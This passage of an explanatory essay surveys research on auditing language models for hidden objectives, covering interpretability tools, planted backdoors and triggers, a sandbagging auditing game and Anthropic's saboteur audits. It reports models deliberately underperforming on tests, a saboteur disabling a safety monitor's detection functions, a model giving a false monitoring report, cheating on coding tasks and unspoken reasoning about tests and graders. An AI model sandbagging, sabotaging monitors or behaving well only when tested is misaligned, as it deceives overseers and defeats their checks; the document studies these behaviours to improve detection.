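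A tool can also appear to reveal a model's internals when it has only elicited an answer from the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separate these cases experimentally. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions with a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its real rule might depend on whether logging is off, while its stated rule depends on whether the user has authorisation.

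A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third gave a confident false explanation. The auditor, another language model, saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted further decisions. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
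|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the most useful tool was relevance patching, which works backwards from an answer to score how much each fact contributed to it. The calculation uses the model's weights, but the auditor sees only the scores. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing produce much more detail but gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching mostly measured whether a fact affected the decision, while most of the other tools they analysed reflected which fact the model was reading, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

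Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped nearly as much as looking inside the model. A simple program that saw only the ten decisions but assumed the rule was a decision tree was right 76% to 79% of the time. When the rule used four facts, every method's accuracy fell to between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

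### Searching the unexplained remainder

If a hidden objective is in the part of a model that an explanation leaves out, an auditor can search that part directly. Wu and Che learned a shared set of features from four open models, which they call a reference atlas. To audit a fifth model, they ran all five on the same text and fitted a linear map, D, that predicts the fifth model's activations, h, from the shared features, z. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on only the remainder,

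r = h − Dz.

Whatever the fifth model has in common with the others should mostly disappear from r, leaving its peculiarities.

They tested this on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using small adapters to plant three objectives in each: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing that the planets move in Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective's feature ranked first in all six runs. On the Mistral versions, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked its best-matching feature 12th on average, and a crosscoder trained on two models ranked its best-matching feature 9th. An auditor willing to read 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods.

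Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions while the model wrote its answers reduced the share that expressed the objective from 100% to 0%. This is good evidence that the directions affect the behaviour. But the suppression had to be strong and could make answers generic, so it may have removed more than the objective.

The first-place ranking is also less impressive because it relied on examples of the model already expressing the objective. Wu and Che ranked features by how much more active they were in those examples than in control answers. An auditor could use this ranking to find the feature behind a known behaviour, but would have no such examples of an unknown objective and so would have a long list of features to read. On neutral text, the remainder contained 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, even though neither model had a planted objective. The method would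 also treat an objective shared by all the reference models as normal.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without needing examples of it. They train a presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the triggered behaviour. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ most. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Hogwarts can also produce a large difference, which gives the auditor a clue.

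The method ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of 12 suspect models. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and a random order scores between 0.14 and 0.31. The method scored 1.00 for a model that cheats on coding tasks, 0.94 for one that underperforms on purpose, and 0.40 for one with a fixed code word as its trigger. It scored 0.21 for a DeepSeek model tested for political censorship, with no relevant group in the top ten.

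These results depend on the auditor trying something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups that were close because they expect any large collection to contain some. That expectation is reasonable when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is two arbitrary 16-bit numbers. Every ranking also has a top item, even for a clean model, so the auditor still needs a way to decide when a difference is harmless.

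### How often clean models look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute measured false alarms. A red team prepared three clean models and two that were sandbagging, which means hiding their abilities by underperforming on tests. It also gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the auditors. A blue team, which didn't know how many models were sandbagging, investigated for 160 person-hours without training them, then had another 80 hours in which it could. To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each clean model.

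| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on cybersecurity tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It also wrongly accused all three clean models in the first phase and two of them in the second. One clean model, Yew, was a copy of a model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to perform better than the reference because it was larger, and became suspicious when it didn't.

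Cedar normally imitates a weaker model, so its mistakes look honest. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Linear probes for deception had consistently given Cedar high scores, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those scores. The probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's double negatives. The red team hadn't been allowed to train its models against such probes, which would have made the probes even less reliable.

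Cedar's scores jumped when the blue team trained it on a single correct solution, because it already had the ability and had been hiding it. This exposed the sandbagging without explaining anything in the weights. The team ran out of time to try the same training on Oak, but a later test showed that it would have raised Oak's cybersecurity score by 35 percentage points. The training also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, so it can produce false alarms. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the game and found some suspicious features, but it wasn't clear that these would have helped the blue team win. They warn that the game had too few models to give reliable detection rates.

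Anthropic had better results when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two clean ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, with over 97% confidence for each saboteur. All the evidence was in the text. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, and another mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning.

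These saboteurs had not been trained to hide, yet the automated agent working alone exposed only one of them. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The clean models also raised some suspicion. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor said only that the chance of sabotage was below 50%. Treutlein and colleagues say that a real audit would have followed up on such warnings.

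### Internal evidence in audits before release

Before it releases a model, Anthropic looks for problems that nobody planted. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues did this with an automated agent that questions models. The agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in tests. It also found unplanted behaviours that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, the document that accompanied the release. This evidence came from what the model wrote, but more recent audits have also used the model's internal activations.

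Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read natural language descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The case is encouraging because the behaviour arose naturally, but people had already seen it in the model's answers, so the internal evidence helped to trace a known behaviour to its cause.

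The same audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so, and the audit of Mythos Preview found unspoken reasoning about how graders would score its answers. Nobody can verify such findings by observing a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked that the descriptions mentioned tests more often for test conversations than for real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic.

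Anthropic has used internal evidence to explain behaviour and to judge how far it can trust its tests. Such evidence can strengthen the case for releasing a model, but it is much weaker than evidence that would rule out any other objective.

### Would a natural objective be harder to find?

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than many natural ones. Researchers usually add them at the end of training, with a narrow set of examples and often a small adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a natural objective might be more spread out, and there may be no version of the model without the objective to compare against.

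In other ways, planted objectives can be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing. A model that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning might reveal it, or might adapt when auditors tried to expose it. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't train their saboteurs to recognise tests, whereas recent models often recognise them and might behave well throughout an audit.

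The auditors in most of these experiments also knew that there was something to find, which encouraged them to keep looking and left little penalty for a wrong guess. The AuditBench agent always made ten guesses, and all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the main results don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

None of the successful audits needed weight-level detail, but nobody had a complete weight-level explanation, even for the small models in Pando. The experiments therefore show that auditors can often find an objective without one. They can't show how many of the missed objectives such an explanation would have revealed, or whether it would have ruled out hidden objectives in the clean models.

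Missed objectives matter most when an audit is used to claim that a model has none. In the earlier example, a clean result from a scan that detects 80% of hidden objectives lowered a company's estimate of the chance that its model had one from 10% to about 2.2%. A clean result would lower the estimate only to about 8% if the audit detected 22.2% of hidden objectives, the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, and to about 4.5% if it detected 58%, the best tool's overall rate. Both figures assume that the audit never raises a false alarm and that the company's model is no harder to audit than the models in the experiment, which nobody has established.
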